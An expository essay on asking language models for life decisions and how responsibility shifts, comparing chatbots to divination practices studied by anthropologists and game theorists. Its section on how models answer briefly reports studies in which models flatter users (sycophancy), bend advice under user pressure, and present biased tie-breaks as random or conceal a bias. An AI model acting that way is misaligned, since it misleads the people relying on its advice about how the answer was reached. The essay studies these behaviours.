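# Consulting Language Models as Oracles and the Displacement of Responsibility for Decisions

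## Oracles, language models and three senses of responsibility

People who cannot settle a hard choice have long consulted oracles, such as a priestess or thrown shells. Many now ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a bookkeeper has been unhappy at work for a year and cannot decide whether to leave. She describes her situation to a chatbot and asks, "Should I quit?" The chatbot goes through a few considerations and recommends leaving. She resigns that week. Some months later, her savings are running low and she has not found another job. When a friend asks why she quit, she says that the chatbot told her to.

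Requests like hers are common, and *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) opens with nearly the same question. Her later remark is harder to interpret. She may simply be reporting how she chose, or she may be claiming that the decision, and the blame for it, belongs elsewhere. Anthropologists have argued that people have long used oracles to shift responsibility in this way.

### Oracles, divination and randomizing devices

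An oracle is a source outside the person to which someone puts a question and whose answer they treat as settling it. The second half of the definition does most of the work. Had the bookkeeper asked for a list of things people regret after resigning, and then made up her own mind, the same chatbot would have served as a reference book. Cheng and colleagues draw a similar line when they sort people's messages to chatbots: a request to make or approve a decision counts as oracle use, and a request for possible approaches or likely consequences does not. So a horoscope that someone reads for fun is no oracle, while a bossy uncle can be one. ("Oracle AI" has another meaning in AI safety, a system that its builders restrict to answering questions, which is not meant here.)

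Divination is any customary procedure for getting answers from an oracle, whether or not a specialist, called a diviner, carries it out. A classic example is the poison oracle of the Azande of central Africa, which the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in 1937. Hong (2025) recounts one of Evans-Pritchard's cases in *Divination*. The questioner gives poison to a fowl and asks the oracle to kill it if a certain man has committed adultery. The bird dies. The questioner then poisons a second bird and reverses the request, asking the oracle to let this one live if the first verdict was true. It lives, confirming the guilty verdict. The reversal guards against a bad dose, because poison strong enough to kill any bird, or too weak to kill one, would produce contradictory answers.

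Hong's own narrow definition of divination covers communication with gods, spirits or ancestors. The broad definition also includes any cultural practice for obtaining information that looks implausible by the standards of modern science, such as palm reading. A chatbot's career advice probably fits neither definition, since science can easily explain how a program trained on what people have written about jobs can produce some sensible advice about them. Hong notes that scholars do sometimes call algorithmic prediction "divination", but as a criticism. A definition based on procedure, by contrast, leaves open whether the answers are any good. That is useful here because a person can hand a decision over to good advice as easily as to bad.

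A randomizing device is a procedure whose outcome nobody involved can predict or steer, such as drawing lots, tossing a coin or heating a bone. Only some oracles depend on one. In what Hong calls inspired divination, a diviner receives a message directly from a deity and passes it on without using a device. Taiwanese worshippers throw poe, divination blocks that behave statistically much like coins, and typically want three favorable throws in a row before they take a yes as confirmed. Fair coins would give that result one time in eight. A coin toss that decides which team kicks off is not an oracle in any interesting sense, because nobody supposes there was a question to answer.

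People will, however, use a coin to decide the bookkeeper's question. In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt set up a website that tossed a virtual coin for visitors who were stuck on a decision. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) reports that "Should I quit my job?" was the most popular of the important questions, with 2,186 tosses. Two months later, about 56 percent of those who had asked an important question and answered his survey had done what the coin indicated. A coin with no influence would have matched their actions half the time, so heads made a change roughly 12 percentage points more likely than tails did. Levitt thinks this is probably an upper bound, because the participants were volunteers, many never answered the follow-up and some may not have answered truthfully. Even a smaller effect would be striking, because a coin carries no information about anyone's job and so could not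 have given these people advice.

### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot's reply carries information, though it is also partly random. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. Further training then turns this predictor into an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines one common method, in which developers build a second model of which replies people prefer and use its ratings as a reward. This method has a known side effect called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user.

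The finished model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is a setting called temperature. Lowering it gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring token. The software draws a token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole step. As an invented example, suppose the model gives 60 percent to "stay", 25 percent to "wait" and 15 percent to "leave" after the words "I think you should". About one in seven bookkeepers asking the question would then read "leave". Because each new token depends on all the text before it, the rest of the reply would most likely give reasons for leaving. Many current chatbots generate a long stretch of reasoning before they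 answer, which spreads the randomness over thousands of draws but does not remove it.

Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, the answer is often not repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to variation in how many requests a chatbot's servers process together, which changes the order in which they add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the total. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 if the addition is done first and 0.1 if the subtraction is done first. The answer the bookkeeper reads can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at the time.

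Systematic tests suggest that language models' answers vary when a question is repeated, but much less than random answers would. Reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, tried ChatGPT's advice and called the chatbot "a sort of Magic 8 Ball", after the toy that gives a stock answer at random. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found more consistency when it put questions about responsibility in healthcare to 19 model configurations, ten times for each version of a case. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common answer between 63 and 84 percent of the time, compared with 14 or 20 percent for picking at random. Those answers were ratings on a scale, so the figures apply only loosely to a question like "Should I quit?" *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports something similar for open-ended advice about money. The same prompt produced different text and numbers from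 run to run, but the broad pattern of the recommendations stayed the same.

Language models are bad at choosing at random, even when asked to. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, 50 times per task. In the most skewed results, one option received 97 percent of the picks, compared with 25 percent in an even spread. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so the results may not apply well to a chatbot that works through the request first. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a subtler bias when they asked models to break a tie between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick activities that the same model had rated highly in a separate conversation, yet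 their replies mostly presented the choice as random. If the bookkeeper had typed "just flip a coin for me", the answer might well not have been random.

Some of the tilt comes from training and some from the question itself. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, tested how far user pressure could change a model's answers on 100 life decisions, such as quitting a job. Asked "Should I quit my job to protect my health?", one model first said it needed more information, then switched to yes after a follow-up message claimed that most experts answered differently. When users said they did not want to take the action and asked the model to agree, some models moved toward no in more than 70 percent of cases. These models are now old, and even among them, OpenAI's o4-mini hardly changed its answers.

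Newer models still have this problem to some extent. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user considering an offer of duller work at another company asked for research on how much it matters that a job is interesting. Some models endorsed interesting work more or less strongly depending on which company had made the offer, and most never mentioned the bias. The effects across their tests were often small.

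So the bookkeeper's "leave" was partly chance, but it also reflected the text and preferences used in training and the way she described her year. If she typed only twelve months of grievances, a fair amount of the answer came from her. This does not quite fit the idea of an oracle as a source outside the person, and it complicates any claim that the machine made the choice.

### Felt, attributed and owed responsibility

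People who disagree about whether she is responsible for quitting may be answering different questions. Felt responsibility is how responsible the person who decided thinks she is. Attributed responsibility is how far other people hold her responsible. Owed responsibility is how responsible she is by the right moral or legal standard, regardless of what anyone feels.

We can add to the case that her contract required three months' notice, she left within the week, and her employer is suing her for the cost of emergency cover. She may feel blameless because she asked a careful question, got a sensible-sounding answer and followed it. Her friends may still blame her, perhaps more than if she had simply been rash, because they think it foolish to give up a salary on a chatbot's word. A court would most likely hold her liable, since she promised to give notice and her employer never agreed that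 software could release her from that promise. Her own sense of responsibility would then differ from both the social and the legal judgment.

She might instead lie awake blaming herself while her friends are angry at the company that sells the chatbot. Real users seem to do some of both. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found about 50 cases in which people had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, and had often regretted it. Some wrote "you made me do stupid things" or "it wasn't me". Others wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition", which is closer to self-reproach. Such cases were very rare, they concern messages rather than resignations, and the quotations come from machine-written summaries of groups of conversations. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people stop feeling responsible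 once a machine has supplied the words.

Accountability, a separate sense of responsibility, is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. If the bookkeeper lives alone and gives proper notice, the decision is entirely hers and she need not justify it to anyone. A hospital manager who closes a ward on a model's recommendation may have to justify the closure to a board, even if nobody thinks she did anything wrong. "It told me to" would be a weak explanation, because she would still have to say why she followed the recommendation.

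Displacement of responsibility is a shift of responsibility from the person who decides to the source consulted. It can happen in any one of the three senses without the others. Showing that a shift has happened requires a comparison. The bookkeeper's weak sense of guilt is not evidence of a shift if she would have felt just as little guilt after deciding alone or asking her sister. Experimenters can test for a shift in felt responsibility by asking people who decided with and without a machine how responsible they feel, and in attributed responsibility by asking onlookers whom they blame. Establishing what a person owes takes moral argument or law rather than a survey, and the answer may stay the same while everyone's feelings change. A person who feels less responsible might then take less care over a decision for which she will still have to answer in full.

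The question is which of the three kinds of responsibility shifts when someone consults a language model, and under what conditions. This may depend on whether the person could have checked the answer, whether she asked for a decision or only for material to help her decide, and whether the people affected by her choice accept the model as a source worth consulting.

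## How an oracle takes a decision out of a person's hands

The bookkeeper's explanation that a chatbot told her to quit could work as an excuse only if her friend accepted it. Anthropologists have described communities in which nearly everyone would accept such an explanation. The classic account is George Park's *Divination and its Social Contexts* (Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute, 1963), in which Park argued that a diviner can take a decision out of a person's hands, at least as far as the neighbors are concerned.

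### Park's argument

Park argues that people consult a diviner when they have a plan that is hard to adopt, often because it will upset relatives or neighbors whose cooperation they need. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since people settle most uncertain matters by themselves. The diviner removes "agency and responsibility" from the person in the eyes of the public. Because nobody seems to have chosen the plan, those who dislike it have nobody to quarrel with and can go along with it more easily. Park's term for making a decision acceptable to the people it affects is legitimation.

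Among the Yoruba of southwestern Nigeria, people consult a diviner about where to build a house. Choosing a site also means choosing whether to stay with one's kin or leave them. Suppose (the details are invented) that a man has fallen out with his older brother and wants to build across town. If he simply announces this, his brother will take it as an insult and other relatives will have to choose sides. If he asks a diviner about both sites and the diviner finds the family plot unlucky, he can move and everyone can express regret. In his summary of the case, Hong says that divination "depersonalizes" the decision. Park writes that the diviner provides "a legitimating sanction upon a process of structural realignment", which means that a kin group can split without anyone being held responsible.

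Park distinguishes legitimation from psychological relief. A worried man might feel better and less responsible after praying alone about the move, but his brother would be just as offended. Park describes a shift in the responsibility other people assign to the man, so they have to know about the consultation and take it seriously. The man need not feel any less responsible. He may have wanted to leave all along, and he decided which sites to ask about.

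In Park's other main case, from the Yao of southeastern Africa, people who doubt a diviner's verdict take the matter to another diviner. If a consultation put a decision beyond argument, nobody would seek a second opinion, so legitimation seems to come in degrees. When half a family rejects a verdict, the other half may still feel justified in acting on it, but the dispute continues. How much a person loses by accepting a verdict probably matters too. Someone identified as a sorcerer may lose far more than the Yoruba brother, who loses a neighbor, and so has a stronger reason to object.

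It is hard to tell from such cases how much difference the diviner made. That would take a comparison between families who consulted one and similar families who did not, and Park was arguing from ethnographic descriptions. Perhaps most of the moves that diviners approved would have gone ahead anyway. Victor Turner's work on the Ndembu of Zambia makes this a serious possibility. According to Turner, whom Hong cites, Ndembu diviners drew out the tensions among their clients and worked toward a decision that matched the majority's view. A diviner who does this is partly announcing an agreement that already exists. (That can still be useful, since people who privately agree may not know it.)

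### Why the answer has to look like nobody's

If a diviner simply gave his opinion, the offended brother could accuse him of taking a bribe, or accuse the man who is moving of picking a friendly diviner, and the quarrel would start again. Boyer (2020), in *Why divination?*, argues that divination very often heads off this complaint through what he calls ostensive detachment, a visible demonstration that the diviner is not the author of the answer. When a diviner throws pebbles and reads the pattern, onlookers can see that he did not arrange them. Zeitlyn (2021), in *Divination and Ontologies*, restates this as freeing the diviner from responsibility for the answer, which makes him a disinterested party. Park's argument seems to need this step, in which the diviner shows that he did not make the choice the man passed to him.

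Boyer uses detachment to explain why people find divination persuasive. Listeners normally discount a statement when the speaker stands to gain from it. An answer with no apparent author seems free of anyone's interests, which makes it more persuasive than gossip or advice, regardless of how much information it carries. A biased neighbor may know a good deal about who stole a goat, while a diviner's pebbles carry no information about the theft.

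On Boyer's account, detachment matters most when a verdict will harm somebody. In *"Following the science" is a dangerous illusion*, he gives examples of the kind of trouble that arose in the Central African village where he did fieldwork: a man has felt exhausted for a long time, and a married woman has had several miscarriages. Both have seen Western-style doctors, and everyone understands that something is physically wrong with them. People still want to know why it happened to these two and why now, and they assume that somebody may be causing it by witchcraft. If each family argued for the culprit that suited it, the village could break into camps. A divined verdict gives everyone a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Almost everyone gets an agreed version of events and loses little, while most of the harm falls on the person it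 blames.

In *Truth-making institutions*, Mercier and Boyer (2021) extend this account to oaths, ordeals, judicial torture and trial by jury, all of which produce an officially valid description of what happened. They explain these institutions partly by epistemic vigilance, the mental processes with which people judge whether to believe what others tell them, and partly by people's skill at recruiting allies. People can use a truth-making institution to turn the version of events that suits them into one that everybody knows and accepts. So even if nobody can influence how the pebbles fall, somebody with a stake in the answer may have chosen when to throw them and what to ask.

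An oracle's detachment can also be doubtful. *The Agential View of Misfortune* (2024) retells a case that the anthropologist Bruce Knauft described among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea. A man died alone in the forest, apparently by accident. He had a stormy relationship with his wife, who would normally have been the main suspect. After rituals and a trance, a specialist inspected the scene, found occult traces of attackers from outside, followed their trail until it faded and cleared the woman. She later provided him with sexual services, which *The Agential View of Misfortune* presents as a sign of how much such specialists gain from their position. Whatever his motives were, a specialist who searches for invisible tracks is free to find almost anything.

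The Azande's poison oracle left much less room for this. *Spiders In and Out of Court* suggests that its great political importance was no coincidence, since operators could not easily manipulate it and its yes-or-no answers left them little to interpret. Azande witchfinders, by contrast, spoke in hints that their listeners had to complete. Hints protect people from blame in another way, because both the witchfinder and his client could later deny having accused anyone.

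### Two neighbors and a random verdict

In *Oracles*, Leeson (2014) models focal points with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He considers petty grudges, which no court can settle. For example, one neighbor boasts, the other never pays a compliment, and each thinks the other owes him an apology. Each can press for the apology or yield by offering one himself. If both press, the quarrel grows and may become violent. The payoffs below fit his model, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

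| | B presses | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A presses** | 0 each | A gets 4, B gets 2 |
| **A yields** | A gets 2, B gets 4 | 3 each |

An exchange of apologies would give each of them 3, but it is not stable, because anyone who expects an apology does better by pressing. It would be stable for one to press and the other to yield. The trouble is that the neighbors are in identical positions, so nothing settles who should give way. Leeson concludes that each will press with some probability *p*, at the level where the other does equally well by pressing or yielding. If B presses with probability *p*, A can expect:

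- from pressing, 0 × p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p
- from yielding, 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

The two are equal when *p* is one third. Each neighbor then expects about 2.67, and one time in nine they clash.

Suppose they consult an oracle whose verdict is equally likely to favor either of them. The neighbor it favors presses and gets 4, whereas yielding would have given him 3. The other yields and gets 2, whereas pressing would have given him 0. Neither gains by ignoring the verdict as long as he expects the other to follow it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players' choices depend on a shared signal. Each neighbor now expects 3, the average of 4 and 2. The improvement comes entirely from avoiding the clash, since every other outcome gives the pair a total of 6. Randomness alone would not have helped, because the neighbors were already choosing at random without the oracle.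 Leeson's argument therefore differs from Omar Moore's older hypothesis, which Park disputed, that oracles help by making people's choices unpredictable.

The oracle can be somewhat biased and still leave both neighbors better off. If it favored A with probability *r*, he would get 2 + 2*r* on average, which is more than 2.67 whenever *r* is above one third. The neighbors can tolerate less bias when a clash is more dangerous. If each got −16 when both pressed, then without an oracle each would press only one time in nineteen and expect about 2.95. An oracle would then have to favor each neighbor at least 47 percent of the time to leave him better off. Only an even chance suits both neighbors whatever the payoffs, and Leeson argues that the Zande procedure came close to providing it.

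The poison, benge, was a strychnine-type substance from the root of a creeper, according to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*. A man whose crops had failed or whose wife was ill would ask the oracle whether a particular neighbor was bewitching them. Leeson notes that he chose somebody with whom he was already on bad terms. If the verdict was guilty, a messenger laid a wing of the dead fowl in front of the neighbor, who said he was sorry and had known nothing about it, then blew out some water as a sign of goodwill. If the verdict was innocent, the questioner dropped his suspicion and became friendly again, which Leeson counts as an implicit apology.

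Zande beliefs about witchcraft made it easy to apologize. People could be witches without knowing it, and most families had some, so the accused could not disprove the verdict by searching his memory. He could accept that he had caused the harm without admitting that he meant to. Others held him responsible, but only mildly and temporarily, and did not treat him as a witch afterward. Evans-Pritchard reports that the Azande blamed witchcraft for most misfortunes, but not for those clearly due to incompetence, breaking a taboo or failing to observe a moral rule. A man accused of lying or adultery could not defend himself by saying that somebody had bewitched him.

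Other parts of the Zande practice match the model less well. Leeson illustrates the model with two neighbors who agree to abide by a Magic 8 Ball's answer and then shake it together. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum, the Azande consulted benge away from their homes to keep the matter secret. The accuser chose when to ask and whom to name, and the accused might hear nothing until the wing arrived. Custom also kept almost all women from consulting the oracle, and a man too poor to own poison or fowls had to persuade someone else to do it for him. Leeson concedes that conflicts involving women and the poor were probably the most likely to go unresolved.

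Two neighbors might also consult separately and each receive a verdict against the other. Leeson puts the chance of this at about 6 percent if both ask at the same time, but his figure covers a single attempt, and half of all attempts give no valid answer. If both men kept trying until they got a valid answer, the chance would be 25 percent. Neighbors with conflicting verdicts would need another oracle, such as the chief's, to break the tie. Leeson thinks double consultations were rare, but he acknowledges that there are no data on how often the Azande used benge. His model therefore shows how a random verdict could have made both neighbors better off, but not whether it ended Zande quarrels sooner.

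### What clients want from a diviner

The Azande said they wanted to know who was bewitching them. They did not describe consulting oracles as a way to coordinate their apologies. Hong thinks anthropologists have been too quick to discount such statements. He argues that people consult diviners mainly to get accurate information, and cites as evidence how much trouble they take over it.

Generals in ancient Greece and China repeated their divinations before and during campaigns. Hong quotes the historian Lisa Raphals, who points out that a general who only wanted to raise morale or build consensus would have had every reason to stop after a good omen. A Nupe diviner in Nigeria who cast his shells several times explained that nobody believes something important after hearing it only once. The Quiché Maya wanted the same result four times before they accepted the cause of an illness.

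The Zande double test, which reverses the question for the second bird, is a more ingenious example. Suppose each bird dies with probability *d*, independently of the other bird and of whether the accused is guilty.

| First bird | Second bird | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dies | lives | guilty, confirmed | d(1 − d) |
| lives | dies | innocent, confirmed | (1 − d)d |
| dies | dies | void | d² |
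| lives | lives | void | (1 − d)² |

If the poison kills half the birds (*d* = 0.5), the test confirms guilt 25 percent of the time, confirms innocence 25 percent of the time, and is void 50 percent of the time. If a stronger poison kills nine birds in ten, the test confirms guilt 9 percent of the time and innocence 9 percent of the time, and is void 82 percent of the time. Evans-Pritchard saw 22 of 49 birds die from the poison, which puts *d* at about 0.45, close to the first case.

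Guilty and innocent verdicts are equally likely in every version of this calculation. Stronger or weaker poison produces more void results but leaves the valid ones evenly balanced. This helps Leeson's case more than he claims, because he says that only poison that kills about half the birds will give valid verdicts. The balance does depend on both birds having the same chance of dying. If an operator could raise the first bird's chance to 0.6 and lower the second's to 0.4, confirmed guilty verdicts would outnumber innocent ones by more than two to one. The Azande had some protection against this, because the interested parties sat a few feet away and largely directed the operator's actions. Dose size may not have mattered much either. Of eight fowls that Evans-Pritchard observed, three died after one dose and five survived two.

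So the double test was a good check on the poison, but it could not reveal that the birds' deaths had nothing to do with guilt. A guilty neighbor and an innocent one faced the same 25 percent chance of a confirmed guilty verdict, so a questioner who thought his neighbor 30 percent likely to be guilty before the test should have thought the same afterward. The Azande were testing whether the answers were consistent, which did not show that they were true. This does not undermine Hong's argument, which is about what the questioners were trying to do.

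*Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* describes spider divination among the Mambila of Cameroon, which also allows only questions with two possible answers. When the answers contradict each other, Mambila diviners treat this as a reason to explore new possibilities rather than as a failure. Their method is harder to discredit than the Zande one, and the people present have more influence over the outcome.

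Some ordeals may have produced real information indirectly. In medieval Europe, courts could order a defendant to plunge an arm into boiling water, believing that God would protect the innocent. Leeson has argued that only innocent believers would have agreed to do it. Officials could then infer innocence from a defendant's willingness and quietly make sure that the water was not boiling. If he is right, the ordeal worked because defendants knew whether they were guilty and revealed it by their choice. The Zande test could not work this way because it relied on a chicken, which could not know whether the neighbor was guilty.

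Besides repeating tests, clients check the diviners themselves. Many consult several, and in parts of eastern and southern Africa they prefer one who does not know them. The Chagga-Rombo of Kilimanjaro favor diviners from other villages, and the Gisu of Uganda go to distant diviners who will not have heard local gossip. Hong argues that clients prefer strangers because a stranger who describes their troubles correctly must have some ability, whereas a neighbor might simply know about them. He notes that choosing a stranger is also a form of ostensive detachment. Consulting a stranger therefore suits both clients who want the truth and clients who want a verdict their relatives will accept.

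Shopping around is even harder to interpret. If a man wants a particular answer and each diviner gives it half the time, he has a seven in eight chance of hearing it at least once in three consultations. He can stop there if he wants an excuse, but if he wants the truth, he has as much reason to check a welcome answer as an unwelcome one. The generals are good evidence for Hong's view because they kept seeking omens even after receiving favorable ones. The Yao who took disputed verdicts elsewhere could have been looking for a more accurate answer or a more convenient one.

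Even a sincere test of a diviner can favor what the client already thinks. Hong retells the case of a sick Gisu schoolboy named Charles, who sat through a diviner's guesses about ancestors, ghosts and witchcraft and denied them all. Charles did suspect witchcraft, and one of the people the diviner named was a plausible culprit, but he kept this to himself because he wanted the diviner to find the answer unaided. Suzette Heald, the anthropologist who recorded the case, observed that a diagnosis had to seem plausible to the client, usually by confirming existing suspicions. A diviner who told Charles something true but unexpected would probably have failed his test.

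In *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, Hong and Henrich found a similar concern with accuracy during fieldwork among the Nuosu of southwest China between 2019 and 2022. To diagnose an illness, a Nuosu diviner rubs an egg over the patient's body, drops the yolk into a bowl of water and reads the bubbles to identify the ghost responsible. Many diviners admitted that they relied on intuition. Clients were often skeptical, and diviners tried to signal that they were honest. Hong and Henrich criticize scholars who explain divination by its hidden functions, and they list Park among those who treat it as a means of claiming legitimacy and power.

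They concentrated on illness partly because people take it so seriously, which limits what their findings imply about Park. A sick person who appeases the wrong ghost expects to stay sick, so accuracy matters to him directly. A man choosing between two house sites may never learn whether the other one would have been unlucky, but he will soon know if his choice has caused a quarrel with his brother. Clients may well care more about accuracy in some consultations and more about acceptance in others.

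### Whether the audience has to believe

Hong argues that divination's social effects depend on people having some faith in the answers. A Greek general could use the entrails of a sacrificed animal to time an attack because his soldiers thought that gods communicated in this way. Hong asks readers to imagine how soldiers in a modern, secular army would react to a general who did the same.

Chinese astrologers regarded the planet Mars near the star Antares as a terrible omen for the ruler, and some emperors pushed the responsibility onto their ministers. In 7 BCE, under the Han dynasty, someone fabricated a report of this omen, which modern calculations show could not have occurred that year. The emperor forced his chancellor to kill himself to take responsibility. The chancellor could be blamed only because people took the omen seriously, whereas Park's Yoruba diviner leaves nobody to blame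 for the split in the family.

Park can accept most of this. He was writing about responsibility in the eyes of the public, so his argument already assumed that the public respects the diviner. But he does have to give up any suggestion that the social benefit is enough to explain why people consult diviners. The Yoruba man may sincerely want to know which site is unlucky, and peace in the family may be a side effect. The man's efforts to get an accurate answer even help Park's argument, because his relatives will more readily accept a verdict if he went to a stranger, repeated the test and was visibly prepared to hear the answer he did not want.

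It is less clear that the audience must believe the answer. Leeson, like Hong, says it must, because people who thought benge unfair or prone to error would refuse to follow it. But his own model does not require this belief. When the other neighbor presses, the one who lost the verdict gets 2 by yielding and 0 by pressing too. He should therefore yield if he expects the other to press, even if he privately thinks the birds died at random. Similarly, drivers stop at a red light without thinking that those with a green light deserve to go first. Zeitlyn adds that clients often consult a diviner without sharing the diviner's view of the world. He quotes the scholar Kirstine Munk, who observed that some users of astrology in northern Europe do not believe in it.

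When a verdict demands little, then, it may be enough for people to expect one another to abide by it. A man can easily apologize for witchcraft he never knew he had committed. Hong describes a verdict with much graver consequences among the Shona of Zimbabwe. After an illness or death, the women of a village might each have to give a diviner a token, such as a string of beads, to examine. He kept every token except that of the woman he found guilty. She could demand another diviner, but if he also found her guilty, her husband would send her back to her family and seek to end the marriage. A woman in her position has every reason to ask whether the verdict is true, and would hardly accept it just because everyone had agreed to follow it. Hong's condition therefore seems to matter most when the stakes are high.

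People hold someone less responsible for a decision when they believe in the oracle behind it, even if the person who consulted it does not. When the Yellow River, which is usually muddy, ran unusually clear, China's Yongzheng Emperor declared that his dead father was showing approval of his rule. Many people suspected him of having usurped the throne. The historian Mark Elvin, whom Hong quotes, considers the emperor's own opinion of the omen a mystery but thinks he must have expected many others to find it convincing. If Yongzheng privately thought it was nonsense, he could have felt fully responsible for taking the throne while his subjects credited heaven. Conversely, a sincere believer among skeptics may feel that the decision was never his while everyone blames him for it. This could easily happen to the bookkeeper if her friend thinks little of chatbots.

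## What chance contributes to a decision

In Leeson's model, an oracle helps two quarreling neighbors because both see the same verdict and the verdicts favor each of them about equally often. A fixed rule that they take turns apologizing might do just as well. Other writers make bolder claims for chance itself, arguing that it can make people harder to predict, keep favoritism out of a choice, or help someone find out what she wants. If any of these claims is true, people have a reason other than escaping blame to consult a coin or a cracked bone.

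### Unpredictable hunters

When caribou were scarce, Naskapi hunters in what are now Quebec and Labrador heated the shoulder blade of a caribou they had already eaten until it cracked. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, quoted in *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019), says they read the cracks and burnt spots as a kind of map showing where to hunt. In *Divination: A New Perspective* (1957), Omar Khayyam Moore proposed that the bones helped because the cracks had nothing to do with where the caribou were. Hunters who relied on experience would keep returning to the grounds where they had done well until they had killed too many of the animals there or taught the rest to stay away, whereas following the cracks would spread the hunters around. Barrett and Doughty called Moore's analysis a classic in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making* (1999).

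An example shows when this would work. Suppose there are two hunting grounds, east and west, and the hunters can succeed only if they pick the one with the herd. The table gives their chance of picking correctly under two assumptions about the herd.

| How the hunters choose | Herd moves to the ground they hunt less often | Herd ignores the hunters and is in the east 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
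| Always east | 0% | 70% |
| East 80% of the time | 20% | 62% |
| At random, with even odds | 50% | 50% |

If the herd avoids the busier ground, hunters do worse the more they favor one ground. Choosing at random guarantees them an even chance of meeting the caribou, whatever the herd does. Hunters who alternate strictly have no such guarantee. They will meet the caribou every time if the herd simply leaves the ground where it was last hunted, but never if it learns the pattern.

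Moore's worry about over-hunting is a weaker reason to choose at random. If a ground mainly needs time to recover, the hunters should alternate between grounds, since a random choice between two sends them straight back to the last one half the time. If the herd ignores the hunters, as in the right-hand column, the hunters would do better to go where the caribou usually are than to choose at random.

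In the 1963 article that set out his account of legitimation, Park doubted that the bone readings were very random. He also thought there were few activities in which people gain by scattering their choices. His first doubt is understandable, because somebody has to decide which crack counts as a trail. A hunter with a hunch about the east may well find an eastward crack, and if his hunches determine the reading 80 percent of the time, the party is in the situation shown in the second row of the table.

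Lothar Georg Vollweiler and Alison Sanchez went further in *Divination: "Adaptive" from Whose Perspective?* (1983). They argued that the hunters did not randomize, that caribou numbers did not rise and fall with human hunting, and that people in many cultures steer divination toward their own preferences. If they are right about caribou numbers, over-hunting was not much of a danger. A herd might still avoid places where it has recently met hunters, which is the assumption behind the left-hand column. But if the hunters never randomized, the bones could not have made them unpredictable.

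A steered reading could still have been useful in the way Park described. If the party came home with nothing, the man who had read the bone could blame the cracks. This would have protected him as a randomizing device would, even though his reading was predictable.

### Rice fields and omen birds

Michael Dove's work on the Kantu' of Borneo offers a better-supported case for random choice. *How to Choose With Less Than Perfect Information* (2014) reprints at length an essay about his research by the journalist Michael Schulson. The Kantu' grow rice in poor forest soil and burn off new fields every year. To choose a site, a farmer walks through the forest until he sees the right combination of birds from seven species, which the Kantu' regard as the sons-in-law of God. Dove arrived in the 1970s expecting the birds to indicate something useful, such as good soil or smaller trees. He followed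 the farmers, watched the birds and measured each household's harvest, and found no correlation between omens and crops. The rules were so intricate, even distinguishing between birds on the left and on the right, that the farmers looked to him like "people who were rolling dice".

Dove gave up on the puzzle and changed his dissertation topic. A decade or two later, he realized that the randomness might be the purpose, and he made that argument in *Uncertainty, Humility, and Adaptation in the Tropical Forest* (1993). Nobody in the forest can predict floods, droughts or pests months ahead, but people are tempted to try, usually by planning for last year's weather. If farmers all reason the same way, they will plant in the same sort of place, and one flood can ruin them all.

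Suppose ten households each plant one field, either by the river or on a hill. A flood destroys the riverside fields one year in ten, and a drought destroys the hill fields equally often, but in different years. If all ten households plant by the river, the whole village loses its crop one year in ten. If each household chooses at random, it still has a one in ten chance of losing its own crop, but the whole village loses its crop only when all ten happen to choose the site that fails, about once in 5,000 years. In other years, if people share food, those with a harvest can feed those without.

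The Kantu' benefit because their households farm different sites. Unpredictability, the benefit Moore had in mind, doesn't help them, because the weather doesn't respond to where they plant. They could get the same benefit by spreading out on purpose. A village that sent five households to the river and five to the hill would never lose everything to a single flood or drought. Without the birds, though, someone would have to decide which families got the site that looked worse that year, and those families might resent it.

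Dove's measurements are good evidence that the omens carried no information about the harvest, but weaker evidence that the omens helped the farmers. A test of the benefit would compare the spread of Kantu' fields with that of fields belonging to similar farmers who choose sites some other way. The objection about steering applies here too, because a farmer who keeps walking until he sees the right birds can do most of his walking in a part of the forest he already likes.

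### Ties, and keeping bad reasons out

Suppose two families have applied for one subsidized apartment, and a housing officer finds them equal on everything the rules tell her to consider, such as overcrowding, illness and time on the waiting list. If she now goes by her own judgment, something irrelevant will probably sway her. One mother may remind her of her own sister, or she may find the other family's accent off-putting.

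The political theorist Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that a lottery is valuable when good reasons cannot decide between the remaining options. Reasons of any kind have no influence on a fair draw, so favoritism, bribes and prejudice cannot affect who wins. Stone calls this the sanitizing effect of a lottery. Excluding good reasons too would ordinarily be a drawback, but here they have already narrowed the options as far as they can.

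The argument is harder to apply when the claims are close but not equal. Suppose the officer would recognize the stronger claim 90 percent of the time when it comes from a family like her own, but only 30 percent of the time otherwise. A draw would give the stronger claim a 50 percent chance in both cases, which is a clear gain for families unlike hers. But if the two cases are equally common, the family with the stronger claim would get the apartment only 50 percent of the time overall, instead of 60. How much accuracy to give up for equal treatment is a moral question.

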